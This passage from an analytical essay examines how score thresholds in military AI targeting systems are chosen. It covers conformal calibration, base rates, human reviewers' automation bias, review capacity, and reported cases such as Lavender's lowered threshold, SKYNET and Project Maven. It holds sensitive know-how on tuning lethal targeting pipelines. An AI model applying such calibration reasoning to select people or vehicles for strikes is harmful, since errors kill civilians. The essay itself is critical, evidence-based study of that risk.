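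The same reasoning can cap false positives. Suppose a commander has the scores of 199 civilian vehicles from the area and wants to flag at most 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles. The formula gives position 200 × 0.995 = 199, so the threshold is the highest of the 199 scores. If the next civilian vehicle comes from the same traffic, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when ranked with the others, so its chance of ranking first and being flagged is 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent. With fewer than 199 vehicles, the method can't guarantee that rate at any threshold, and the system would have to flag nothing. The 0.05 percent rate in setting C would require at least 1,999 vehicles.

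This sample can be smaller than the 600 vehicles that testers would need to confirm setting B because the guarantee is weaker. The 0.5 percent is an average over all the samples of 199 that the commander might have drawn, and about one in seven of those samples would produce a threshold that flags more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles. With 999 vehicles, that risk falls to about 3 percent.

The guarantee is also an average over vehicles. If water tankers make up 2 percent of civilian traffic, a system could flag a quarter of them and no other civilian vehicle, and still meet a cap of 0.5 percent. Similarly, Roth noted that a method that covers 95 percent of people could fail for everyone in a group that makes up less than 5 percent of the population. Setting a separate threshold for each group helps, but it needs enough labelled examples of each, and groups overlap.

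A cap on false alarms does not make a detector useful either. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that conformal prediction's guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the output is then uninformative. If the cap allowed 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles to be flagged as military, a detector that scored vehicles at random would stay within it but find only 0.5 percent of the military vehicles.

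All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. Soldiers may have collected the 199 vehicle examples in dry weather, before the shelling started and the farmers fled on tractors. Fog can last for days, so the next hundred vehicles may all differ from the sample in the same way. Enemy soldiers who learn that the system ignores ambulances have a reason to travel in them. Each of these breaks exchangeability, and the calculation does not detect it.

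A small amount of unfamiliar data can go unnoticed if inspectors check only overall coverage. In one test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), one image in ten came from a distorted collection. Standard conformal prediction still covered the promised 90 percent of images overall, but it fell short on the images where the model was least reliable.

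Taylor and colleagues describe how much of the guarantee remains when conditions shift. The bound loosens by an amount that depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old, which in practice nobody knows. A promised error rate of 0.5 percent then becomes 0.5 percent plus an unknown amount. Giving more weight to recent examples can help, but choosing the weights involves guesswork.

### What a local threshold would need

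To set a threshold for a particular theatre, someone would first have to estimate the base rate there, most obviously by identifying a random sample of vehicles. Suppose a team checks 300 vehicles in the city and finds 3 military ones. The true military share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, which puts the precision of setting B between about 20 and 79 percent. Narrowing that range would require checking thousands of vehicles, and the share would change with the next evacuation or offensive.

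The number of flags can be used to calculate how many military and civilian vehicles there are, but only if the classifier's error rates have stayed the same. Suppose the classifier flagged 90 percent of military vehicles and 5 percent of civilian ones at setting A, but the local false positive rate has risen to 6 percent. The system would flag about 68 of the 1,000 city vehicles instead of 58, and a calculation using the old rates would put the number of military vehicles at 22 instead of 10. A commander who trusted that figure would see a reason to lower the threshold, although only the false positive rate had changed.

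The second requirement is labelled local data. Pictures of enemy vehicles are scarce. Stein and colleagues had 24 training pictures of each vehicle type, and on the public web they found camouflaged pictures of only seven of the 15 types. Pictures of ordinary traffic are much easier to get. In a city where 99 vehicles in 100 are civilian, a unit could skip the labelling, treat every vehicle as civilian, and set the threshold to flag 0.5 percent of the total. Most of the flagged vehicles would be military, so the threshold would come out near 3.1, which is stricter than B and would flag only about 0.09 percent of civilian vehicles. This shortcut errs toward protecting civilians, but it would find only about 41 percent of the military vehicles. At the front, where half the vehicles are military, the same shortcut would find about 1 percent of them.

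Researchers are also looking for ways to do without local labels. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) carries a calibration over from one sensor to another using unlabelled pairs of observations from both, then corrects for the remaining mismatch. This could help an army that fits a new camera to an old drone, but it would not reveal that the enemy had started using civilian lorries, because a pair of pictures of the same lorry does not show who is driving it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes another method, which estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled images and adjusts the scores to match, so a threshold based on those scores depends on how good that estimate is.

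Separate thresholds for different conditions also require someone to know which condition applies. Taylor and colleagues' software couldn't reliably recognise fog from the camera picture alone. A person can see the fog, but a munition that flies into it from clear air has no one to identify the change.

The third requirement is feedback after strikes, but even a random sample of strikes shows only how many of the system's targets were real. To learn whether a lower threshold would have been safe, or how many launchers the system missed, an army would have to track some vehicles at every confidence score and identify them without attacking them.

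In the meantime, software can detect drift by checking whether the images or scores have changed since testing. Ankur Taly of Google told the National Academies workshop that large changes in the inputs don't necessarily change a model's performance, so a drift alarm is a reason to check some vehicles rather than a measurement of error. At the same workshop, Paul Scharre of CNAS urged the Pentagon to create the processes and authority to keep retraining algorithms on data from the field. Each new version would need a new threshold.

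### Two reasons to move a threshold

The probability that a detection is right varies with the base rate, the weather, camouflage and decoys, and local measurements can settle it. They cannot settle how serious an error would be, which also varies with context and depends on who is standing nearby, what an escaped launcher would do and whether there is time for a second look.

A fixed threshold on the score mixes the two. By the cost-ratio formula, using setting B at the front implies that a false positive is about 26 times worse than a miss. Using it in the city implies that a miss is almost four times worse than a false positive. The implied judgment reverses because the base rate changes, though nobody has changed their view of civilian lives. Fixing a minimum probability instead, as a law could, would avoid this reversal.

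Taylor and colleagues propose a design for cars in which the user chooses how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. The software separately estimates the probability that each detection is real, then uses both numbers to decide which detections to keep. The researchers fitted the estimates once, to 21,831 frames of driving footage, so the probabilities could become inaccurate in new places, but the user would at least know which of the two numbers was wrong.

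In a targeting system, such a design would make it harder to pass off one kind of change as the other. If a staff officer reports that an evacuation has left far fewer civilian vehicles in the city, others can check the report against drone footage, and the threshold should fall if it is true. An officer who wants a lower threshold because headquarters needs more targets is asking for a different cost ratio. If the system shows only one dial, the log does not distinguish between the two requests.

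Some facts affect both the probability that a target is military and the harm from attacking it. On a crowded street, any given vehicle is less likely to be military, and an attack would kill more bystanders even if the vehicle is a real target. A commander who raises the threshold once because the city is full of civilians may have allowed for only one of these effects, and a single number won't show which.

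## Whether human review makes up for a low threshold

A badly chosen threshold seems to matter less when a person approves each target the software proposes. An army could then set the nomination threshold low, so that it misses few real targets, and rely on reviewers to reject the civilian vehicles. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, lists human supervision among the factors that determine how high a facial recognition threshold needs to be. She also urges armies to allow enough time to verify the software's proposals. How much a low threshold matters therefore depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch.

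### What remains after review

At setting A in the city, where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the invented classifier flags 9 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 percent of the flagged civilian vehicles and 10 percent of the flagged military ones. The reviewer then removes about 40 civilian vehicles but approves about 10, along with about 8 military vehicles, so more than half of the approved targets are still civilian.

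The same reviewer would get very different results at the other settings:

| Setting | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Share of approved vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| B | 5.6 | 1.0 | 85% |
| C | 3.1 | 0.1 | 97% |

This reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. That is useful evidence, but a vehicle flagged at A in the city starts with odds of only about 1 to 5.5. For 95 percent of approved vehicles to be military, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than 1 in 100 of the false candidates while still approving 9 in 10 of the real ones.

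A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on the outcome, and only 15 percent of the approved vehicles are military. Approving only the vehicles whose displayed score is high enough has the same effect as raising the threshold in the software.

The reviewer's 80 percent rejection rate has to hold for civilian vehicles that the classifier has already mistaken for military ones, and these may also be the hardest for a person looking at the same picture. Suppose half of the 50 false candidates are water tankers that look like fuel trucks from above, and the reviewer rejects only one in five of those but still rejects four in five of the rest. About 25 false candidates then get through with the 8 real ones, so fewer than a quarter of the approved vehicles are military. A test on ordinary traffic would not reveal this, because most ordinary cars are easy to reject.

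A second reviewer with the same error rates would help a great deal if the two made their mistakes independently. Requiring both to approve would then let through about 7 real and 2 false candidates. But two people looking at the same blurred tanker will often make the same mistake. A different source of information, such as a record of where the vehicle has been or a call to troops nearby, is more likely to catch the error.

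### Following wrong advice

Experiments give some idea of how often people accept a machine's mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether each recommendation was right or wrong.

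Participants with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate a 25 percent probability for this group, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Describing the AI program as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised the probability by less than two percentage points.

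But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who is wrong to do so.

In a 2025 follow-up reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. Among the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting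 for differences such as practice scores.

The civilian rate is close to that of the invented reviewer, who passes 20 percent of false candidates. At the cadets' rate, the reviewer would pass about 4 false candidates at setting A along with the 8 real ones, so a third of the approved vehicles would be civilian. The comparison probably makes real reviewers look better than they are, because participants answered before they got advice, whereas a reviewer sees the machine's answer from the start. The percentages also leave out people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

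The cadets adjusted to the quality of the source better than the young civilians did. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but the experiment can't confirm this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent, and they took the survey three years later, for a little course credit. The experiment did not test either group when tired or under fire.

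Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent. These rates would suggest widespread distrust of machines, but the cadet figure is probably too high. It is based on 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which the 236 cadets would have received AI advice whether or not it contradicted their first answer. The "rejections" therefore seem to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice.

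Neither experiment tested what people do when the software flags nothing. Reviewers who see only the software's nominations can reduce false positives but cannot catch targets it missed.

### Rare targets and frequent false alarms

A strict threshold may also lead reviewers to stop looking closely, because nearly every nomination is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people accept more of a machine's mistakes when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

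A loose threshold has the opposite drawback, since reviewers may come to distrust the system's nominations. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid watched a simulated system for faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt the students' performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made them respond less readily to warnings and also rely less on the aid when it gave no warning, while misses seemed to have only the second effect. At setting A in the city, a reviewer who has learned that most nominations are wrong may reject a real launcher.

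People also miss things simply because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find weapons and tools in simulated baggage. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

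The reason people miss more targets when targets are rare matters for choosing a threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other objects when targets became rare. People did change their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting a target. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. The shift was larger when people were told after each trial whether they were right. Reviewers in a war rarely learn the answer so quickly, so some laboratory results probably exaggerate how much their criterion would shift.

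A stricter criterion makes reviewers reject more false candidates but also more real ones. The rarity of real targets may therefore protect civilians, but it undermines the purpose of a low threshold, which is to find more real targets. Suppose the threshold drops below A until the software flags 20 percent of civilian vehicles. It then flags 9.8 of the 10 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones, so about one nomination in 21 is a real target, instead of one in six or seven. If this raised the reviewer's miss rate from 10 to 20 percent, the number of real targets approved would fall from 8.1 to 7.8, even though the software had flagged more of them.

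The effect can be much larger for things that reviewers almost never see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted items that appeared in more than 1 percent of cases 92 percent of the time, but spotted those that appeared in less than 0.15 percent of cases only 27 percent of the time. Reviewers might miss an unfamiliar type of launcher just as often.

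*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and making them respond more slowly. Only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In targeting, a false alarm would be a civilian vehicle that the reviewer approves as a target.

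### How many candidates reviewers can check

Staff numbers often limit the choice of threshold before anyone considers the consequences of errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (2021), which Ish, Ettinger and Ferris of the research organisation RAND wrote for the Pentagon, models software that marks items as useful for an analyst who has time to review only some of them. Under most conditions in the model, the best threshold marks exactly as many items as the analyst can review.

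In the city example, suppose reviewers have time to check 30 vehicles. At setting A the software nominates nearly 60, and if reviewers check 30 at random, they will see about 4.6 military vehicles on average. Raising the threshold to 2.0 cuts the list to about 30, of which 8 are military. Raising it further to B leaves 11 nominations, 6 of them military, and reviewers have time to spare. If reviewers stayed at setting A but checked the highest-scoring vehicles first, they would get the same result as with the threshold of 2.0.

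In this model, the only harm from a false positive is the analyst's lost time. That is a fair assumption for sorting intelligence reports, but a false positive that gets past a targeting reviewer can lead to deaths. The invented reviewer approves about 7 military and 4.5 civilian vehicles with the threshold of 2.0, compared with 5.6 military and 1 civilian with B. The capacity rule favours 2.0 because it finds more targets.

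If the unit doubles its reviewing staff, the rule lowers the threshold to about A, and the number of civilian vehicles approved rises from 4.5 to 10. More reviewers would make targeting safer if the added time went to the same 30 vehicles, but under the rule they review more vehicles instead.

Capacity also depends on how long each check takes. In an eight-hour shift, one person can check 48 candidates at ten minutes each, or 1,440 at the 20 seconds that Israeli reviewers reportedly spent on some approvals. A headquarters that says its threshold matches its review capacity has therefore already decided how careful a check needs to be.

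Matching capacity isn't always best, even when the goal is to find the most targets. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models hospitals and public services that flag people for help, where people respond unpredictably to flags. In one example, each of 100 people has a 10 percent chance of asking for a service, which rises to 60 percent if the software flags them. If the service can help 40 people, it should flag the 60 with the highest scores, because on average 36 of them and 4 of the others will ask. If it can help only 10, matching capacity would mean flagging nobody, because on average 10 people would ask without any flags. Flagging the top 30 is better. More people then ask than the service can help, but more of those it helps need it.

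A targeting staff faces something similar when reports from troops and other sensors compete with the software's nominations for the same reviewers. Chan and colleagues don't study military uses, and their model, like RAND's, measures what the service achieves but leaves out what happens to people it flags by mistake. But their other results also apply to buyers of targeting software. In a simulation based on hospital data about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the achievable benefit. The model with the smaller area under its ROC curve, a measure of overall accuracy, could do up to 22.8 percent better than the other when each used its best threshold. Ish and colleagues likewise found that which system is more useful can depend on how much of its output people have time to review.

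In Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence*, Doug Matty, then director of the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, described tests in which software chose which detections to show a soldier. He said that showing the right information at the right level of confidence "actually accelerated the mission" because users weren't flooded with false detections, and concluded that keeping a person involved was "not a huge time sink". The article gives no mission times, thresholds or error rates. His claim is plausible, since soldiers have less to check when they see fewer detections, but a faster mission is not evidence that they caught more of the remaining mistakes or that the software hid few real targets.

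Matty's team planned for the software to consider both its confidence in a detection and how surprising the detection was, so that it would alert a person to a possible enemy commando team near headquarters even if the evidence was ambiguous. In effect, this lowers the nomination threshold for events that would be especially dangerous to miss, which is sensible if the only consequence is that somebody takes a look.

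### The reviewer's own threshold

People who judge doubtful objects also have a threshold, though they rarely state it. The invented reviewer, who passes 90 percent of real candidates and 20 percent of false ones, can be described by two bell curves about 2.1 standard deviations apart, with a criterion between them. If the criterion became half a standard deviation stricter, the reviewer would approve about 7 military and 4.5 civilian vehicles at setting A. If it became half a standard deviation looser, the figures would be about 8.6 and 18. In both cases, the software and the reviewer's ability to tell the vehicles apart would be unchanged.

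Correll, Park and colleagues measured such a criterion with a simple video game in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). Players saw photographs of Black and White men in places such as parks and railway stations. Each man held either a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or a phone, and players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In the second of the four studies, 44 students had 630 milliseconds for each decision and earned money for their points.

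Players could tell armed from unarmed men about equally well whether the men were Black or White. The curves for armed and unarmed men were 2.48 standard deviations apart for Black men and 2.47 for White men. But the criterion, or threshold for shooting, was −0.24 for Black men and 0.03 for White men, so players needed less evidence to shoot a Black man. Per 20 men of each kind, they shot 3.3 unarmed Black men and 2.4 unarmed White men, and failed to shoot 1.5 armed Black men and 2.5 armed White men. These figures exclude six misleading pictures. When those were included, the difference for unarmed men was no longer statistically significant.

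Half of the men in the game were armed, so under the cost formula these criteria correspond to shooting a White man when the chance that he was armed exceeded about 52 percent, and a Black man when it exceeded about 36 percent. The players acted as if mistakenly shooting an unarmed man were roughly as bad as failing to shoot an armed one when the man was White, and about half as bad when he was Black, though probably none of them would have endorsed weighing the errors this way.

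The game awarded 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. It deducted 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The right decision was therefore worth 25 points more than the wrong one when the man was unarmed and 50 more when he was armed, so a player who wanted the most points should have shot anyone more than a third likely to be armed. Players came close to that standard for Black men but gave White men more benefit of the doubt than the points rewarded, so stating the payoffs didn't ensure that people applied them equally.

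Training may make soldiers less biased than students playing a game. In later tests, police officers did not set a lower criterion for shooting Black men, although members of the public did. But *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, which tested police and civilians with pictures of Arab and White men, again found bias in both errors and response times. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, time pressure also matters, as bias tends to show up as wrong decisions when players have 630 milliseconds and as differences in the speed of correct ones when they have 850. Reviewers of drone video usually have much longer, but a headquarters that wants more approvals per hour reduces that time.

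A reviewer can also replace a machine's correct identification with a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own judgment.

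A software threshold can be inspected, but a reviewer's criterion has to be estimated from their decisions on cases with known answers. That criterion may differ between two people on the same shift, or between the first and eighth hours of a shift.

Armies could estimate how often reviewers approve false nominations by mixing vehicles of known identity into the queue. With 200 civilian vehicles, they could measure a pass rate of 20 percent to within about six percentage points, though the vehicles would have to be ones that had fooled the classifier. Reviewers would also have to be unable to recognise the planted vehicles, because people who know they are being tested may look harder than they normally do late in a shift. Planted cases are less promising as a way to improve review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did not improve detection over having two people read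 each image.

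## What is known about thresholds in use

Armed forces rarely publish the thresholds or error rates of their targeting software, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, interviews and investigations of particular strikes. The fullest account concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used to rate people in Gaza. It also seems to be the only case in which a user of a targeting system has publicly described lowering its threshold during a war.

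### Lavender's threshold

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit behind Lavender, had described a similar machine in a book without naming it. He listed belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months among the incriminating features.

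"Col. Yoav", who commanded the unit's data science and AI centre, said in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The magazine obtained footage of the lecture. His statement suggests that before the war, the unit that built the system, or people close to it, set the threshold.

The system's users also changed the threshold during the war, according to a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. He said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors were shouting for more targets. Critics of letting commanders control the threshold fear this kind of change. B. did not say who authorised the change, how far the threshold fell or how many people the army attacked as a result.

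### A broader definition of a target

The number of people Lavender marked also depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. The system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but B. said the total kept changing depending on "where you set the bar." When the definition was broad, he said, the system also marked civil defence workers and police officers, who helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

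Lowering the threshold adds people to the list who resemble the known militants less closely, while widening the definition of a militant lengthens the list by changing who counts as a known militant. One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. A rescue worker could therefore get a very high rating, and raising the threshold might not remove him from the list.

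A wider definition of a target can also hide errors, whereas a lower threshold would normally raise the measured error rate. Suppose an army marks 1,000 people, of whom 850 are fighters, 100 are police officers or rescue workers, and 50 have no connection to the armed group. The error rate is 15 percent if only fighters count as targets, but 5 percent if police and rescue workers count too.

The officers described several other decisions that affected who came under attack:

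| Decision | Who made it, according to the officers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which militants the army could attack at home | The army, after 7 October 2023, extended this from senior commanders to all ranks | Dozens of possible targets became tens of thousands |
| Which people served as examples in training | The data science team | More people with civilian patterns of communication on the list |
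| The rating needed for an attack | B. said "we", without naming who approved it | More people to attack on slow days |
| Whose return home would trigger an alert | Sometimes relatively junior officers, one of whom added about 1,200 people on his own initiative | More people whom the air force could bomb at home |
| How many civilians could die in an attack on a junior militant | The army, which allowed 15 in the first week, then 5, then more again | The lower limit made attacks "really difficult" |

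The last decision concerns bystanders rather than identification, but a strict limit could stop an attack whatever the target's rating. The officer who added 1,200 people did so because the number of attacks had fallen. He said it made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and one that people at high levels did not make. His account fits neither the model in which engineers fix the settings nor the one in which a responsible commander weighs them for each mission.

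+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses that people made all these choices. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the magazine that the technology was a problem, but that how armies used it depended on "human decisions".

### The 10 percent error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying a link to Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Unit 8200 had refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters before this check, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024).

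The random sample was a better test than many armies are known to have run, but its 90 percent figure applies only to the settings in use at the time. In the invented vehicle example, 93 percent of the vehicles flagged at setting B are military, but only 38 percent of the additional vehicles flagged at the looser setting A are. If officers later attacked people with lower ratings, the 90 percent figure would overstate how often they were right about those people.

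It is also unclear what counted as a correct identification. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants as well as fighters. But B. took the result to mean that 10 percent of the people on the list did not belong to the armed wing. If the staff counted police officers as correct identifications, the share outside the armed wing was higher than 10 percent.

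The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90 percent figure. If 90 percent of the 37,000 were genuine, the list contained 33,300 militants, but The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's armed wing at about 25,000 to 30,000. Palestinian Islamic Jihad had several thousand fighters, who could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had missed hardly anyone. More than 10 percent of the entries were probably wrong, unless the estimates were too low or the definition of a militant had become broader.

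Even a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, not counting relatives who would die in an attack on their home. But not everyone on the list was attacked, and the officers gave no total for those who were.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man.

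B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Even raising the threshold to 99 would not have prevented many of these errors, because the rating may have been right about the phone's previous user. Preventing them would have required checking who was using the phone.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It also told +972 Magazine that an analyst must independently examine each target. Four days after the report came out, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended the use of Lavender in collecting and analysing intelligence (UPI, 2024).

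The IDF's denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with Col. Yoav's lecture. His slides showed a machine that learned the features of known Hamas members and rated other Palestinians by how similar they were, and he said it had helped to identify missile squad commanders in 2021. But he also said that people make the decisions, which is the IDF's position too. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts, interprets the IDF's technical description as a store of intelligence that the software fills with people according to "pre-set parameters". If that reading is right, someone decides in advance whom the software should pick out, even by the IDF's account.

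There is therefore good evidence that Israeli intelligence rated people and applied a threshold to the ratings. The evidence that officers lowered it during the war is much weaker, since it rests mainly on B.'s account. The Guardian's report doesn't confirm it independently, because the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed the same six officers for both publications. The officers' accounts also don't fully agree on timing. Several said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, while another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. E. said the army stopped mainly to save bombs, so the supply of munitions may have limited the attacks more than any threshold did.

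### SKYNET and 55 million people

Published figures exist for SKYNET, an older American system that also scored people. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to search Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. In 2015 the news site The Intercept published slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. The NSA's analysts reported that, at a threshold that would miss half of the couriers, one version of the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent and an improved version had a rate of 0.008 percent.

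The records covered about 55 million people, so even these small rates would wrongly flag many. The table shows how many for each rate. The last column assumes, for illustration, that there were 1,000 couriers and that the system found 500 of them.

| False alarm rate | People wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are couriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

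Lavender's reported results imply a false positive rate close to SKYNET's 0.18 percent. If Lavender rated all 2.3 million people in Gaza and wrongly marked 3,700, its rate was about 0.16 percent. Yet 90 percent of its selections would have been right, compared with 0.5 percent of SKYNET's, because militants made up more than 1 percent of Gaza's population and couriers perhaps one in 55,000 of the Pakistanis SKYNET rated.

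The NSA's rates may also have been too optimistic. The analysts had only seven known couriers with which to train and test the classifier. If it found three or four of the seven, its true miss rate could be roughly 10 to 90 percent. The false alarm rates came from a sample of 100,000 phone users, so a rate of 0.008 percent is eight people. The statistician Patrick Ball criticised the method in Ars Technica in 2016, partly because the NSA drew its training and test examples from the same small group.

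Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had one of the highest scores. He travelled to interview militants, so his movements resembled a courier's. Zaidan denied belonging to al-Qaeda. If he had been on a list for review, a colleague's phone call could have explained his score.

The Ars Technica article suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides contain no evidence that the NSA passed anyone to the drone programme because of a score. He has a good point, since couriers are useful to an intelligence agency for leading it to the people they serve, and a list of 4,900 phones to investigate is long but manageable. The 50 percent miss rate is convenient for comparing classifiers, and nothing shows that analysts used the threshold that produces it. The figures support the narrower conclusion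 that killing people because of these scores alone would have been indefensible.

### Project Maven's early detections

Lavender and SKYNET scored people by their records. Project Maven began with a simpler task, finding objects in drone video, and still had trouble. Its first models reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. Katrina Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that the models examined each video frame separately, so the marks on the screen flickered, and that they were also "picking up everything".

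A threshold alone can cause flickering. Suppose the display shows only detections that score above 0.5, and a man's score is 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next. His box will appear and disappear although he hasn't moved. Lowering the threshold would steady his box but add boxes around rocks and trees. Requiring detections in several frames would help, but with a weak model no setting works well.

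Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, that the operators disconnected the software. The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside them. He encouraged them to adjust how the detections appeared, for example as an outline instead of a blob that could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says the early software mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus.

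Other figures are harder to interpret. Manson's book also gives a detection accuracy below 30 percent for the first models in new terrain, and at times below 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). If "accuracy" means precision, most of the boxes were wrong, and an operator would respond by raising the threshold. If it means recall, the software missed most of the objects, and an operator would lower the threshold.

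Detecting a person can also save a civilian. Manson describes an occasion when American forces were about to strike and the software quickly spotted a farmer walking across a field. The human observers took about 40 seconds to notice him, and the strike did not go ahead. When software looks for bystanders, a missed detection can lead to a civilian's death, so caution calls for a low threshold. A single threshold for "person" would work badly if the same system searched for both fighters to attack and civilians to avoid.

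### Maven's later accuracy

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The published comparison gave no false alarm rate, so part of the soldiers' advantage might have come from being more willing to call doubtful shapes tanks rather than from being better at recognizing them.

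Officials have been less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the software can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". An NGA official named Munsell had been more cautious in June 2023, saying of the hoped-for performance that "we're not there" (Via Satellite, 2023).

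Performance probably improved after that, but a figure for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. Bateman and Manson write that in the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the models were not adapted to snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including of the tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight. The old threshold may have produced different error rates with the retrained models, and no published account mentions whether anyone adjusted it.

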